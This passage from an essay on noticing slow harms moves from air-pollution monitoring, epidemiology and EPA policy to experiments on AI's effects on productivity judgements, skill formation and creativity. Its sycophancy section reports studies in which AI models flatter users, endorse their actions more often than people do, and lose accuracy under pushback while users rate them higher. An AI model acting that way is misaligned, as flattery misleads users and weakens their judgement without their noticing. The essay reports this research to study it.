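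Reported levels of coarse particles rose by 35% immediately after automation and stayed higher. The air cannot have become that much dirtier on the days cities changed their equipment, so officials had apparently been reporting about 74 micrograms for every 100 that the new machines recorded. The gap tended to be larger in poorer cities and in more polluted ones, so the public figures were least reliable where people most needed them. Online searches for masks and air filters increased after the switch.

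The government also began publishing readings in real time, in three waves of cities during 2013 and 2014. *From Fog to Smog* (2024), by Panle Jia Barwick, Shanjun Li, Liguo Lin and Eric Zou, used the staggered timing and covered more than 300 cities. Once readings were available, people adjusted their daily activities to the level of pollution and bought more protection against it. The paper estimated that this reduced deaths from air pollution by about 7%.

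This benefit came mainly from people protecting themselves, which differs from societal correction because an air purifier reduces the smoke its owner breathes without reducing what factories emit. Private protection might even weaken the demand for rules if the most influential people can afford it, as Bales suggested about AI harms. In China, however, the government also acted on the pollution.

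In January 2013, severe smog covered northern China. On January 12th, the US embassy in Beijing recorded more than 800 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre, over 30 times the World Health Organization's daily guideline at the time. In September, the government published a plan to cut average levels around Beijing by 25% by 2017, with smaller cuts around Shanghai and in the Pearl River Delta. The plan restricted coal burning and made local officials responsible for the results. In March 2014, the premier, Li Keqiang, declared war on pollution. Beijing's official annual average fell from about 90 micrograms in 2013 to 58 in 2017 and about 30 in 2024.

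The campaign was sometimes harsh. In the winter of 2017, officials banned coal stoves in northern villages before gas had reached all of them, and some families went without heating.

The smog probably made the plan more ambitious, but it is uncertain how much it mattered as a focusing event. The government had already adopted a standard for fine particles in 2012, and the first 74 cities started publishing readings on 1 January 2013, less than two weeks before the worst day. Embassy readings had also been contradicting official reassurances for more than four years. As in London in 1952, people were already collecting data when the disaster struck.

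### Delhi: noticing without correction

People in Delhi have plenty of information about their air. About 40 official stations publish readings throughout the day, and newspapers report them every winter. Fine particles averaged close to 100 micrograms per cubic metre in 2025, more than twice India's annual limit and about 20 times the World Health Organization's guideline. In November 2025 residents gathered at India Gate, a monument in central Delhi, to demand clean air, and the police detained many of them.

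The authorities respond mostly to peaks in the readings. Under a plan in force since 2017, worsening air triggers a series of emergency measures, including limits on lorries, older cars and building work. Schools may also close. Officials lift the measures when the air improves. In October 2025 the city government tried to produce rain to wash the smog away by releasing salts into clouds from an aircraft, but the air was too dry and little or no rain fell. These efforts do little about pollution during the rest of the year, when levels are lower but still unhealthy.

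Delhi lacks the capacity to act on so many sources of pollution at once. The pollution comes from vehicles, industry, power stations, household fires, dust and burning crop stubble, and much of it blows in from other states. Farmers in Punjab and Haryana burn stubble because they have only a few weeks between harvesting rice and sowing wheat. They are also a powerful group of voters. When Parliament created a commission in 2021 to manage the region's air, it exempted farmers from the law's criminal penalties. Inspectors are also scarce, with about half the posts at India's state pollution boards vacant in recent years.

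"Capacity" would explain little if the only evidence for it were whether a city had cleaned its air. Legal authority and staff numbers are better evidence because researchers can check them separately. It also helps to compare Delhi with its own past. Around 2000, the Supreme Court forced the city's buses to switch from diesel to natural gas, and the switch was complete by the end of 2002. Delhi could clean up a source that was easy to identify and under one government's control, but it has not managed to clean up dozens of sources under several governments. Beijing's pollution also came partly from neighbouring provinces, but China's central government could set targets for those provinces and punish officials who missed them.

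Delhi's pollution persists even though people can see it and broadly know where it comes from, as was true of Victorian smoke. This is consistent with premise 2, but it counts against the hope that monitoring AI's effects would be enough on its own. The American monitoring programme included the embassy in New Delhi, but even the upper estimate of the programme's average effect, a reduction of 4 micrograms, is tiny compared with the reduction the city would need.

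### Rising income as an explanation

Income may explain part of the difference between Beijing and Delhi. China in 2013 was richer per person than India is today, and perhaps people demand clean air once they can afford it. In *Economic Growth and the Environment* (1995), Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger compared pollution readings with national income across many countries. Pollution tended to rise as poor countries grew richer and then start falling, in most cases before income reached $8,000 a person in 1985 dollars.

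Income is unlikely to explain all of the difference. Delhi's residents earn more than twice the Indian average, yet their air is among the worst in the country. National income also rises slowly, so it cannot account for a jump in reported pollution on the day a city automates its monitors. The embassy study compares cities with and without monitors, which removes the effect of growth they had in common, but not the effect of any faster growth in the cities with monitors.

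Income and capacity overlap as explanations, because a richer government can pay inspectors and subsidise cleaner fuel, and a richer household can stop burning wood. Greenstone and his co-authors' results also complicate any comparison that uses official readings. If poor cities under-report pollution the most, their air looks cleaner than it is, and the real link between income and clean air may be stronger than the figures show.

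The income explanation is only partly encouraging for AI. Growth might make people more willing to pay for reliable information or for human control of institutions. But in the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, richer people might want correction more but be less able to get it.

### American plants that estimated their own emissions

Rich countries can also fail to notice. ProPublica's *The EPA Let Companies Estimate Their Own Pollution Levels* describes how American industrial plants report toxic gases to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A large plant may have thousands of valves and fittings that could leak, and measuring every one would be very difficult. Companies may instead use "emission factors", standard figures for how much a process is expected to release. The EPA has recognised since at least 1990 that these factors are unreliable.

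In 2023 the EPA made 20 plants put temporary monitors around their boundaries. ProPublica compared the results with the levels the EPA had predicted from the companies' estimates. In 36 of 37 comparisons, the measured level was higher. Benzene, which can cause blood cancer, was 37 times the predicted level at US Steel's coke works in Clairton, Pennsylvania. At a Dow plant in Plaquemine, Louisiana, vinyl chloride was 156 times the predicted level and ethylene dichloride 1,033 times. Half the plants would have exceeded the limits the EPA was about to introduce.

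The companies may not have meant to mislead anyone. A former EPA inspector told ProPublica that accurate estimates were impossible without measurement, and the agency says it has not determined the cause of the discrepancy. But an honest underestimate can still be worse than no figure. At Clairton, the EPA's model had used the company's numbers to forecast a low cancer risk, so anyone who checked would have found an official reason not to worry. AI companies similarly hold much of the data on how their products affect people.

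Measurement can reduce pollution when it comes with a duty to act, as it did at oil refineries. About a decade ago the EPA required refineries to monitor benzene at their boundaries and to reduce emissions when readings passed a set level. One refinery in New Mexico had an annual average more than 100 times the EPA's prediction, but met the standard by 2022. Levels near other refineries also fell sharply. There was no comparison group, but levels fell so fast that another cause is unlikely. Unlike Delhi's authorities, the EPA could trace each reading to one owner and order that owner to find the leak.

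In 2024 the EPA extended similar requirements to more than 130 chemical plants, coke works and steel mills. US Steel, which had said little in Gary, openly opposed the coke rule. Five Democratic senators, including both of Pennsylvania's, told the EPA that the rule would threaten the steel industry's competitiveness. The EPA estimated that monitoring would cost coke plants about $107,000 a year, though repairing the leaks would cost far more. In March 2025, under President Trump, the agency announced it would reconsider the rules. By late 2025 Trump had exempted about 50 chemical plants for two years, including the one in Plaquemine, and US Steel had applied for an exemption for Clairton.

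## Epidemiology and harms that no single victim can trace

A monitor at a refinery's boundary can show that the refinery is leaking benzene, but it cannot show which cases of leukaemia the benzene caused. Fine particles pose the same problem on a larger scale, because the heart attacks and lung cancers they contribute to look the same as those with other causes. In the 1990s, researchers found strong evidence that these particles shorten lives at concentrations ordinary in the United States, even though they had no disaster to study and could not have identified any individual the particles had killed.

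### The two cohort studies

When smog settles on a city, researchers can count the extra deaths over the following days. *Are passive smoking, air pollution and obesity a greater mortality risk* points out that these are mainly deaths of old or seriously ill people, which the smog may have brought forward by a few months or even days. Such counts miss diseases that develop over decades of breathing ordinary air. To detect those, researchers use a cohort study, in which they enrol people, record their habits and exposure, and wait to see who dies.

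The Harvard Six Cities study enrolled adults between 1974 and 1977 in places with very different levels of air pollution, from Portage, a small Wisconsin town, to Steubenville, an Ohio steel town. Participants answered questions about smoking, education, weight and illness. In *An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities* (1993), Dockery, Pope and colleagues reported on 8,111 of them after 14 to 16 years. After adjustment for other risks, the death rate was 26% higher in Steubenville than in Portage. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, was 8% to 47%, so chance was an unlikely explanation, though the size of the effect was uncertain.

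Smoking was the obvious rival explanation, and a small difference in smoking can look like an effect of pollution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of smokers and 7.5% of non-smokers develop a disease. The disease rate will be 10% in a city where 20% of people smoke and 10.5% in a city where 24% smoke, even if their air is identical. Earlier comparisons of cities could not rule this out because they lacked records of who smoked. Dockery and colleagues had those records, so they could in effect compare smokers with smokers. According to Monforton (2012), the excess in Steubenville was 31% before the study adjusted for smoking and other risks, so those risks explained only a small part of it. The extra deaths were from lung cancer and from heart and lung disease, as one would expect if the air was responsible.

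Still, a study of six cities can compare only six levels of pollution, however many people it enrols, and Steubenville differed from Portage in many ways besides pollution. The American Cancer Society cohort covered many more cities and, according to *Particulate Matter Air Pollution*, included 552,138 adults. Pope and colleagues reported in *Particulate air pollution as a predictor of mortality in a prospective study* (1995) that death rates were 17% higher in the areas with the most fine particles than in those with the least, again after adjusting for smoking.

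Most later studies had similar results. *Long-term air pollution exposure and cardio-respiratory mortality*, a review, lists three successive analyses of the Six Cities cohort, in which each additional 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre was associated with 13%, 16% and 14% more deaths. However, *Particulate Matter Exposures, Mortality, and Cardiovascular Disease* found essentially no association among male health professionals. This suggests that the effect may vary between groups, but it does not outweigh the other results.

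### The 1997 standard and the attack on the data

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its air standards every five years, but the agency had not revised its standard for particles since 1987. The American Lung Association sued, and a federal court set a deadline. In July 1997 the EPA adopted its first standards for fine particles, which limited the annual average to 15 micrograms per cubic metre and the daily average to 65. The two cohort studies were the main evidence that long-term exposure was deadly.

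Groups representing oil companies, carmakers and other manufacturers campaigned against the standards. They argued that some unmeasured difference between cities might explain the deaths, and that nobody knew how such small doses could kill. They also demanded the raw data, which Harvard would not publish because it had promised participants confidentiality.

The researchers instead gave access to the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the car industry both fund. The institute chose an independent team, which checked samples of the records and reproduced both sets of results almost exactly. The team also tested whether education, income, poverty or unemployment could explain the association, and *Non-Chemical Stressors and Cumulative Risk Assessment* reports that they could not. But the association was stronger among people with less schooling, which might help explain the result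 for health professionals. Sulphur dioxide also predicted deaths, so it remained unclear how much of the harm came from fine particles.

The reanalysis appeared in 2000, three years after the EPA acted. The campaign continued, and in 2013 a House committee subpoenaed the agency for the same data.

The 1997 standard is good evidence against premise 3 because no new air disaster prompted it. But it resulted from existing law as well as the cohort studies. The Clean Air Act already required the EPA to keep reviewing the science and allowed a charity to sue when the agency fell behind. Congress had first passed the Act's main provisions in 1970, amid intense public concern.

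### Half a million cases that nobody can identify

Suppose an exposure reaches 100 million people and raises the share who have a common condition from 10% to 10.5%. There will be 10.5 million cases instead of 10 million, or 500,000 extra. If the exposure only adds cases, the attributable fraction is 0.5 / 10.5, or about 5%, so a patient with the condition has about a 95% chance of having developed it anyway.

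Doctors would not notice either. A doctor with 2,000 patients would expect 210 cases instead of 200, and chance alone often moves that number by 13 or more. To detect the difference, researchers would need to compare two large groups, one exposed and one not. The number of people in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.10 and p₂ is 0.105. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size (its power). The study therefore needs about 58,000 people in each group. Because the difference in the denominator is squared, halving the effect would raise the number to about 230,000. If the exposure doubled the risk from 10% to 20%, about 200 per group would be enough.

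A larger study does not correct for smoking or any other difference between the groups. In the earlier example, a four-point gap in smoking produced exactly this half-point rise in disease, and a study of a million people would only measure the wrong effect more precisely. AI companies have enough users to detect very small effects, but it may be difficult to find similar people who do not use AI for comparison.

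### Why courts often ask for a doubled risk

To win damages, a victim usually has to prove specific causation, that the exposure caused this person's illness, as well as general causation. The usual standard of proof in civil cases is "more likely than not", meaning a probability above 50%. If the only evidence is statistical, courts may take the attributable fraction as that probability:

Attributable fraction = (RR − 1) / RR

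The relative risk (RR) is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. The fraction exceeds 50% only if RR exceeds 2. In the example, RR is 1.05, so all 10.5 million patients would lose. For the death rates in Steubenville and Portage, where the ratio was 1.26, the formula gives only about 21%.

The federal appeals court in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995) used this reasoning against families who claimed that a morning-sickness drug had caused their children's birth defects, requiring evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk. Other courts are less strict. In *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), a case about asbestos and colon cancer, New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a doubled risk was one piece of evidence, not a fixed requirement. A plaintiff may also have unusually heavy exposure or no other risk factors, which would raise the probability that the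 exposure caused that person's illness.

The epidemiologist Sander Greenland has objected that the attributable fraction can be much lower than the true probability that an exposure contributed to a person's illness. This is because an exposure may make people ill sooner without increasing the number who eventually fall ill. If pollution brought everyone's heart attack forward by a year, for example, the number of people who ever had one would stay the same, even though the pollution had harmed all of them.

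One remedy is to compensate each patient in proportion to the probability that pollution caused their case. If each case in the example does $100,000 of damage, each patient would receive about $4,760. The total would be $50 billion, equal to the damage done by the 500,000 extra cases. The legal scholar David Rosenberg proposed such a system in 1984. But few people would sue individually for $4,760, so it would work only if they could sue together. Somebody would still have to divide the bill among thousands of polluters.

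### Limits on the total and permits for the parts

Ambient standards avoid these problems because they limit the total level of a pollutant, so the EPA needs to show only general causation. As Vargas (2026) explains in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, the EPA cut the annual limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic meter in 2024 and applies it to a three-year average. A place with annual readings of 8.6, 9.4 and 9.3 averages 9.1 and breaks the limit. The EPA should then list it as a "nonattainment" area, and the state or local government must plan how to reduce emissions. That government can choose which sources to restrict without proving that any of them made a particular resident ill.

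The limit is not a safe level. Most of the evidence suggests that deaths rise steadily with concentration, with no sign of a threshold below which the particles are harmless.

Ambient standards also cover only six common pollutants. For nearly 190 toxic substances, the EPA mainly limits what each type of plant may emit. *Biden's other green promise* (Snider and Reilly, 2022) describes the result in northwest Indiana, where about 20 miles of lakefront hold three large steel mills, including those in Gary and East Chicago, with many other plants nearby. Regulators usually consider each permit alone, without adding up the pollution that residents breathe. When the EPA reviewed its rules for steel mills in 2020, it found an "ample margin of safety" without considering the area's other sources of pollution.

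Suppose the air contains 8 micrograms of a pollutant, 9 would be harmful, and officials approve any plant that adds less than 0.2. Seven plants that each add 0.15 would all pass, but together they would raise the level to 9.05. An official who looked at the total would refuse the seventh, though its owner could fairly complain that it pollutes no more than the others. Reviewing permits one at a time can therefore produce a harmful total even if every official follows the rules and every company tells the truth.

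Michael Regan, who led the EPA under President Biden, said the Clean Air Act gave the agency no explicit authority over cumulative impact but allowed the agency to consider it. New Jersey went further in 2020 with a law that requires officials to weigh combined pollution and to refuse some new plants in heavily burdened areas.

### Leaded petrol and the evidence in people's blood

Leaded petrol caused an acute disaster, but the response did not stop the chronic harm. In 1923 American companies began selling petrol with tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops engines from knocking. The next year five workers at a New Jersey refinery died after exposure to the additive, and several cities and states banned the fuel. In 1926 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, and the companies resumed sales with better protection for their workers. The committee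 also warned that longer exposure might cause less obvious chronic disease and called for more research.

For decades, much of the research on lead exposure came from Robert Kehoe, a scientist paid by industry, who maintained that the body could safely handle lead below a certain level. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. Researchers had mistaken a typical level for a natural one because nearly everyone they could test had already absorbed industrial lead.

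In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues measured the lead in children's baby teeth. Children with high levels scored about four points lower on IQ tests than children with low levels, after adjustment for other differences. No parent could notice a four-point loss in one child. But if a whole population with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 lost four points, the share scoring below 70 would rise from about 2.3% to 4.2%.

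The United States reduced lead in petrol partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, so new cars with converters needed unleaded petrol from the mid-1970s. The EPA also limited lead in the remaining petrol on health grounds, and a federal appeals court upheld those limits in 1976. The court ruled that the agency could act on a significant risk without waiting for proof of actual harm, and could consider lead from petrol together with lead from other sources.

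A national health survey found that average blood lead fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, from about 15 micrograms per decilitre to 9. The decline closely followed the amount of lead sold in petrol. Lead from other sources, such as food cans, was declining too, but an experiment in Italy tested the link to petrol more directly. Researchers arranged for the region around Turin to use petrol containing Australian lead, which has a distinctive mix of isotopes, and found that petrol supplied roughly a quarter of the lead in the blood of the city's residents.

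A blood test measures a person's lead dose from all sources before any symptoms appear. Such tests helped produce national statistics on a harm that no family could see. The Reagan administration had considered relaxing the limits on lead in petrol, but the EPA tightened them in 1982. In 1985 the agency estimated that the benefits of a further cut would far exceed the costs, and ordered refiners to reduce lead in leaded petrol by about 90%. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

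### The EPA's decision to stop valuing the benefits

Economists put a dollar value on reduced risks by asking what people will pay for them. In an example from Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, people pay an average of $10 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, so a group of 100,000 would pay $1 million to prevent one expected death. The method suits diffuse harms because nobody needs to know whose death would be prevented. In recent decades, the lives saved by reducing fine particles and ozone have made up most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation.

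In January 2026, the EPA (2026) said in its analysis of a gas turbine rule that it was "no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 [fine particles] and ozone". The agency would still estimate changes in emissions, but not the monetary value of their health effects. *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved When Setting Rules on Air Pollution* (Joselow, 2026) reported that a supervisor had emailed staff on 11 December 2025 to say that political appointees wanted similar language in all new clean-air rules.

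The agency also used this approach when it repealed the 2024 limits on toxic emissions from power plants. According to Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards*, its analysis listed heart attacks, strokes and lung cancer among the effects of particles but did not quantify or value them. The repeal also removed a source of evidence because, as the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program (2026) notes, the 2024 rule had required coal and oil plants to monitor their particle emissions continuously.

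The EPA argued that its past estimates gave a false sense of precision, especially now that the air is cleaner and the effects of further reductions are less certain. It also criticised using one national figure for the benefit of removing a ton of pollution. That criticism has some merit, because a ton released upwind of a large city does more harm than a ton released in a desert. A spokeswoman told Joselow that not putting a dollar value on health effects did not mean ignoring them, and Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) reported that the agency would resume the estimates once it had better models.

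Uncertainty is a reason to publish a range, however, and the EPA had done that for decades. The agency also continued to publish its cost estimates, although Resources for the Future found that the turbine analysis spent only six lines on their uncertainty. Robinson's *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* gives the EPA's earlier estimates for the 2024 fine-particle standard, which put the cost in 2032 at about $590 million and the benefits at more than $22 billion. Even if the benefit estimate were 37 times too high, the benefits would roughly equal the cost, yet leaving them out makes the rule look like a pure loss.

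Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November 2026, estimates that recent and proposed rollbacks of vehicle and power plant rules will cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. That is about 5,000 a year, more than the official estimate for London's Great Smog. These deaths would be as hard to see as those in the cohort studies, because they would be spread across the United States and no single week's toll would stand out. The estimate comes from a model and depends partly on rollbacks that the EPA has only proposed.

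The fine-particle standard has so far survived. In November 2025 the EPA asked a federal appeals court to strike down its own limit of 9 micrograms, arguing partly that it had not considered costs. The court refused in June 2026, noting that the law forbids the EPA to consider costs when it sets or revises an ambient standard. In July, according to the American Lung Association (2026), another court ordered the agency to identify the areas that exceed the limit by 6 February 2027. Legal duties that outsiders can enforce have therefore protected the standard from an agency that no longer wanted it. In August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), other business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the EPA must consider costs when it revises a standard. If the Court ruled that it must, the agency would have to weigh those costs against health benefits that it has stopped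 valuing.

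## Controlled experiments on noticing slow losses

Epidemiologists could detect the deaths from fine particles because governments record when and why people die. Few agencies keep comparable records of skill or judgement, so if AI is slowly weakening either, correction may have to begin with users who notice the loss. Researchers can test whether people notice such losses by measuring them independently in experiments and comparing the results with what participants report.

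### How people perceive slow change

The same slow change can seem more or less serious depending on how it is shown. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 people about a fictional town where residents skated on a frozen lake. Some participants saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the others saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends. On a scale of 1 to 10, the lake group rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 on average, and the temperature group rated it at 6.6. The lake group also thought temperatures had risen more, although they had not seen any temperatures. Data from five real lakes produced a similar gap.

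A further experiment with 398 people suggests why. Both kinds of data changed at a constant rate, but 73% of those who saw a lake record thought it contained a sudden shift, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. People who believed they had seen a shift rated the impact higher, so the lake record raised the ratings partly by making a gradual change look sudden.

The people who saw temperatures did notice the warming. In a follow-up experiment, both kinds of graph raised ratings above those of people who saw no data. But a graph shows 80 years at once, while residents of a real town experience one winter at a time. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how to present a record than about whether people notice change without one. For gradual disempowerment, a yes-or-no record might show whether a tax office could still operate for a day without AI.

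People can also change their standards without realising it. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some of the students, who then began to count purplish dots as blue. Other participants did the same even when the researchers warned them, told them to be consistent and paid them for it. The effect also appeared when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rarer.

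Those experiments concern a problem that is shrinking, whereas a gradual harm grows. Levari and colleagues tested a growing category only with dots. When blue dots became more common, participants were less likely to call a dot blue. If people judge information in the same way, they may stop seeing mildly misleading answers as misleading once they are very common. This is one way the public's standard could become less strict in Wlezien's thermostat model.

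However, research on visual search has usually found the opposite. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that people miss a higher proportion of targets when targets are rare. If that pattern held for AI harms, a harm would become easier to spot as it spread. It is unclear which pattern judgements about AI would follow.

Outside the laboratory, unusual weather stops surprising people within about five years. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, analysed 2.18 billion tweets posted in the United States between 2014 and 2016, comparing places where temperatures had changed by different amounts since the 1980s. People commented on unusual cold or humid heat at first, but much less after several years of it. They seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier.

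Moore and colleagues also measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Mood was still worse at extreme temperatures after five to ten years of exposure, so people had apparently stopped remarking on the weather without getting used to its effects. The evidence is observational, and people may have noticed the weather without tweeting about it. The result is also less precise for hot weather than for cold.

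A moving baseline has a simple mathematical consequence. If a harm grows by r a year and people compare the present with conditions L years ago, then:

Perceived change = r × L

Suppose L is five years. A harm that grows by one point a year reaches 40 points after 40 years, but people never perceive a change of more than five. A harm that grows by four points a year reaches 40 after ten years, and people perceive a change of 20. Two harms of the same size can therefore cause very different levels of alarm. In the earlier model of pressure, slow growth gave society more time to act, but a moving baseline could remove much of that advantage.

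### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

Even if people can't judge a slow change from memory, they might know how AI affects the work in front of them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this with 16 experienced programmers (Becker, Rush et al., 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers chose 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

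For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the programmers on average expected to need 76 minutes with AI, and after the study they believed they had needed 80. METR estimated that they had needed 119. Experts in economics had also expected AI to save time, by 39%, and experts in machine learning had expected it to save 38%.

The programmers had recorded their times themselves, but they had no comparison because nobody did the same task both with and without AI. The slowdown appeared only when the researchers compared the tasks done with AI to those done without it. One participant found it believable that AI had been a hindrance at the time, but much harder to believe of later models (*I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*).

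The slowdown itself is probably out of date. METR (2026) estimates that in a second trial, which began in August 2025, the ten returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the 47 new participants took 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. Lower pay may have discouraged others.

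The misjudgement may have outlasted the slowdown. METR (2025) considered the misjudgement a much more robust finding of the first trial than the slowdown. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had tripled their speed. Median estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change.

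METR's own staff reported the smallest gains. They may have corrected their estimates because they knew about the first trial, or they may have overcorrected. METR weakly favors the first explanation. If that explanation is right, people can learn to allow for an error they cannot notice, provided someone has measured it.

People can sincerely report a gain while experiencing a loss, so users' satisfaction is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong. However, misjudging one's speed is not itself a gradual harm, and many of these workers may well be much faster with AI.

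### Losing skills without feeling it

AI can also help someone finish a task while leaving them less able to do the next one alone. In Anthropic's experiment *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of Python tools. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, and all of them could search the web. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

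Participants in the AI group partly noticed the loss. They reported learning less, and some said they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. But they said so after the quiz, which may have shown them how little they knew. A programmer at work may never take such a quiz.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. An ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but the students who had used it scored 17% lower in a later exam without AI than students who had never had it. The chatbot users did not think they had learned less. A version that gave hints largely avoided the loss, although its users wrongly thought they had done better in the exam.

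High scores with AI can hide a loss of skill. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Participants chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask for help. Even so, people's performance with AI consistently overstated how well they would do without it.

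These losses are not inevitable. Shen and Tamkin found that people who asked the AI for explanations or put conceptual questions to it scored 65% or more on average, while those who relied on it to write or fix their code scored below 40%. However, each group had only two to seven people, and they chose their own approach. *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence from a randomised experiment with 194 Harvard physics students. A carefully designed AI tutor produced more than double the learning gains of a well-taught class, in less time.

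*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) also found a favourable pattern in the records of 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Among those who reached a major university contest that bans AI, programmers who had shifted more towards AI-era styles of practice tended to get better results. Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it as a substitute. Both kinds of programmer can produce the same work while AI is available, so an employer who never tests them without it could not tell them apart.

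### Flattery that passes for good advice

Users may find it even harder to notice an effect on their judgement, because they need that judgement to notice it. One possible cause is *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter their users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants.

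In one of these, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering AI or a critical one. Those who talked to the flattering AI rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imaginary conflicts, in which online readers had judged the participant's character to be in the wrong. Participants' judgements did not differ significantly according to whether they thought the advice came from a person or from AI.

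The participants also trusted the flattering AI more. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as other participants described the critical AI that way, so the flattered participants evidently did not recognise the flattery as a bias.

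In the conversations about real conflicts, the researchers had told the critical AI to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified, so some of the gap may come from criticism lowering people's confidence rather than flattery raising it. Nobody had established who was right in those conflicts, so greater confidence was not always a mistake. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) makes a better comparison by including a neutral AI that presents several views and, in two of its studies, a challenging AI.

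An experiment with a known right answer avoids the second problem. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a rule about numbers. Of those who saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% found it, nearly five times the share among people who used an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Every example in such a conversation may be accurate, leaving the user no false statement to catch.

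Flattery does not always have a measurable effect. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an ordinary AI with versions told to be objective, mildly flattering or strongly flattering. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week. In another, 198 people used the AI's feedback to revise emails. Which version people used made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions or to the quality of their final emails. But with up to about 50 people per version, the studies could have missed small effects.

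The same experiments show why users may reward a less reliable system. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged each version's answers, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly flattering one 8.7%. Yet participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. A company that relied on user ratings would have little reason to choose the objective version.

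AI can also correct people's beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory describe their reasons to an AI system, which then argued against the theory with evidence specific to those reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Because the researchers had told the AI to persuade people of the truth, the result doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot has this effect. But any account of AI's effect on public knowledge has to include such gains along with the losses.

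### When everyone gains and the group loses

In all the experiments so far, the loss was one that an individual suffered, such as a programmer learning less or a person misjudging a quarrel, and that person could in principle have discovered it by taking a suitable test. AI can also cause losses that don't occur in any one individual.

In the best-known example, *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people wrote very short stories. Some worked alone, while others could get one idea, or up to five, from an AI model. Another 600 people, who did not know which writers had used AI, rated the stories. Access to up to five ideas raised novelty ratings by about 8% and usefulness ratings by about 9%, where usefulness included whether a publisher could develop the story. The less creative writers gained most.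 But stories by writers with access to AI were more similar to one another than those written without it.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) found a similar pattern in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, which reanalysed earlier experiments where ChatGPT had improved people's ideas. In one task, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Nine of those who used ChatGPT called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Each had a reasonable idea and couldn't have known that eight other people had chosen the same name.

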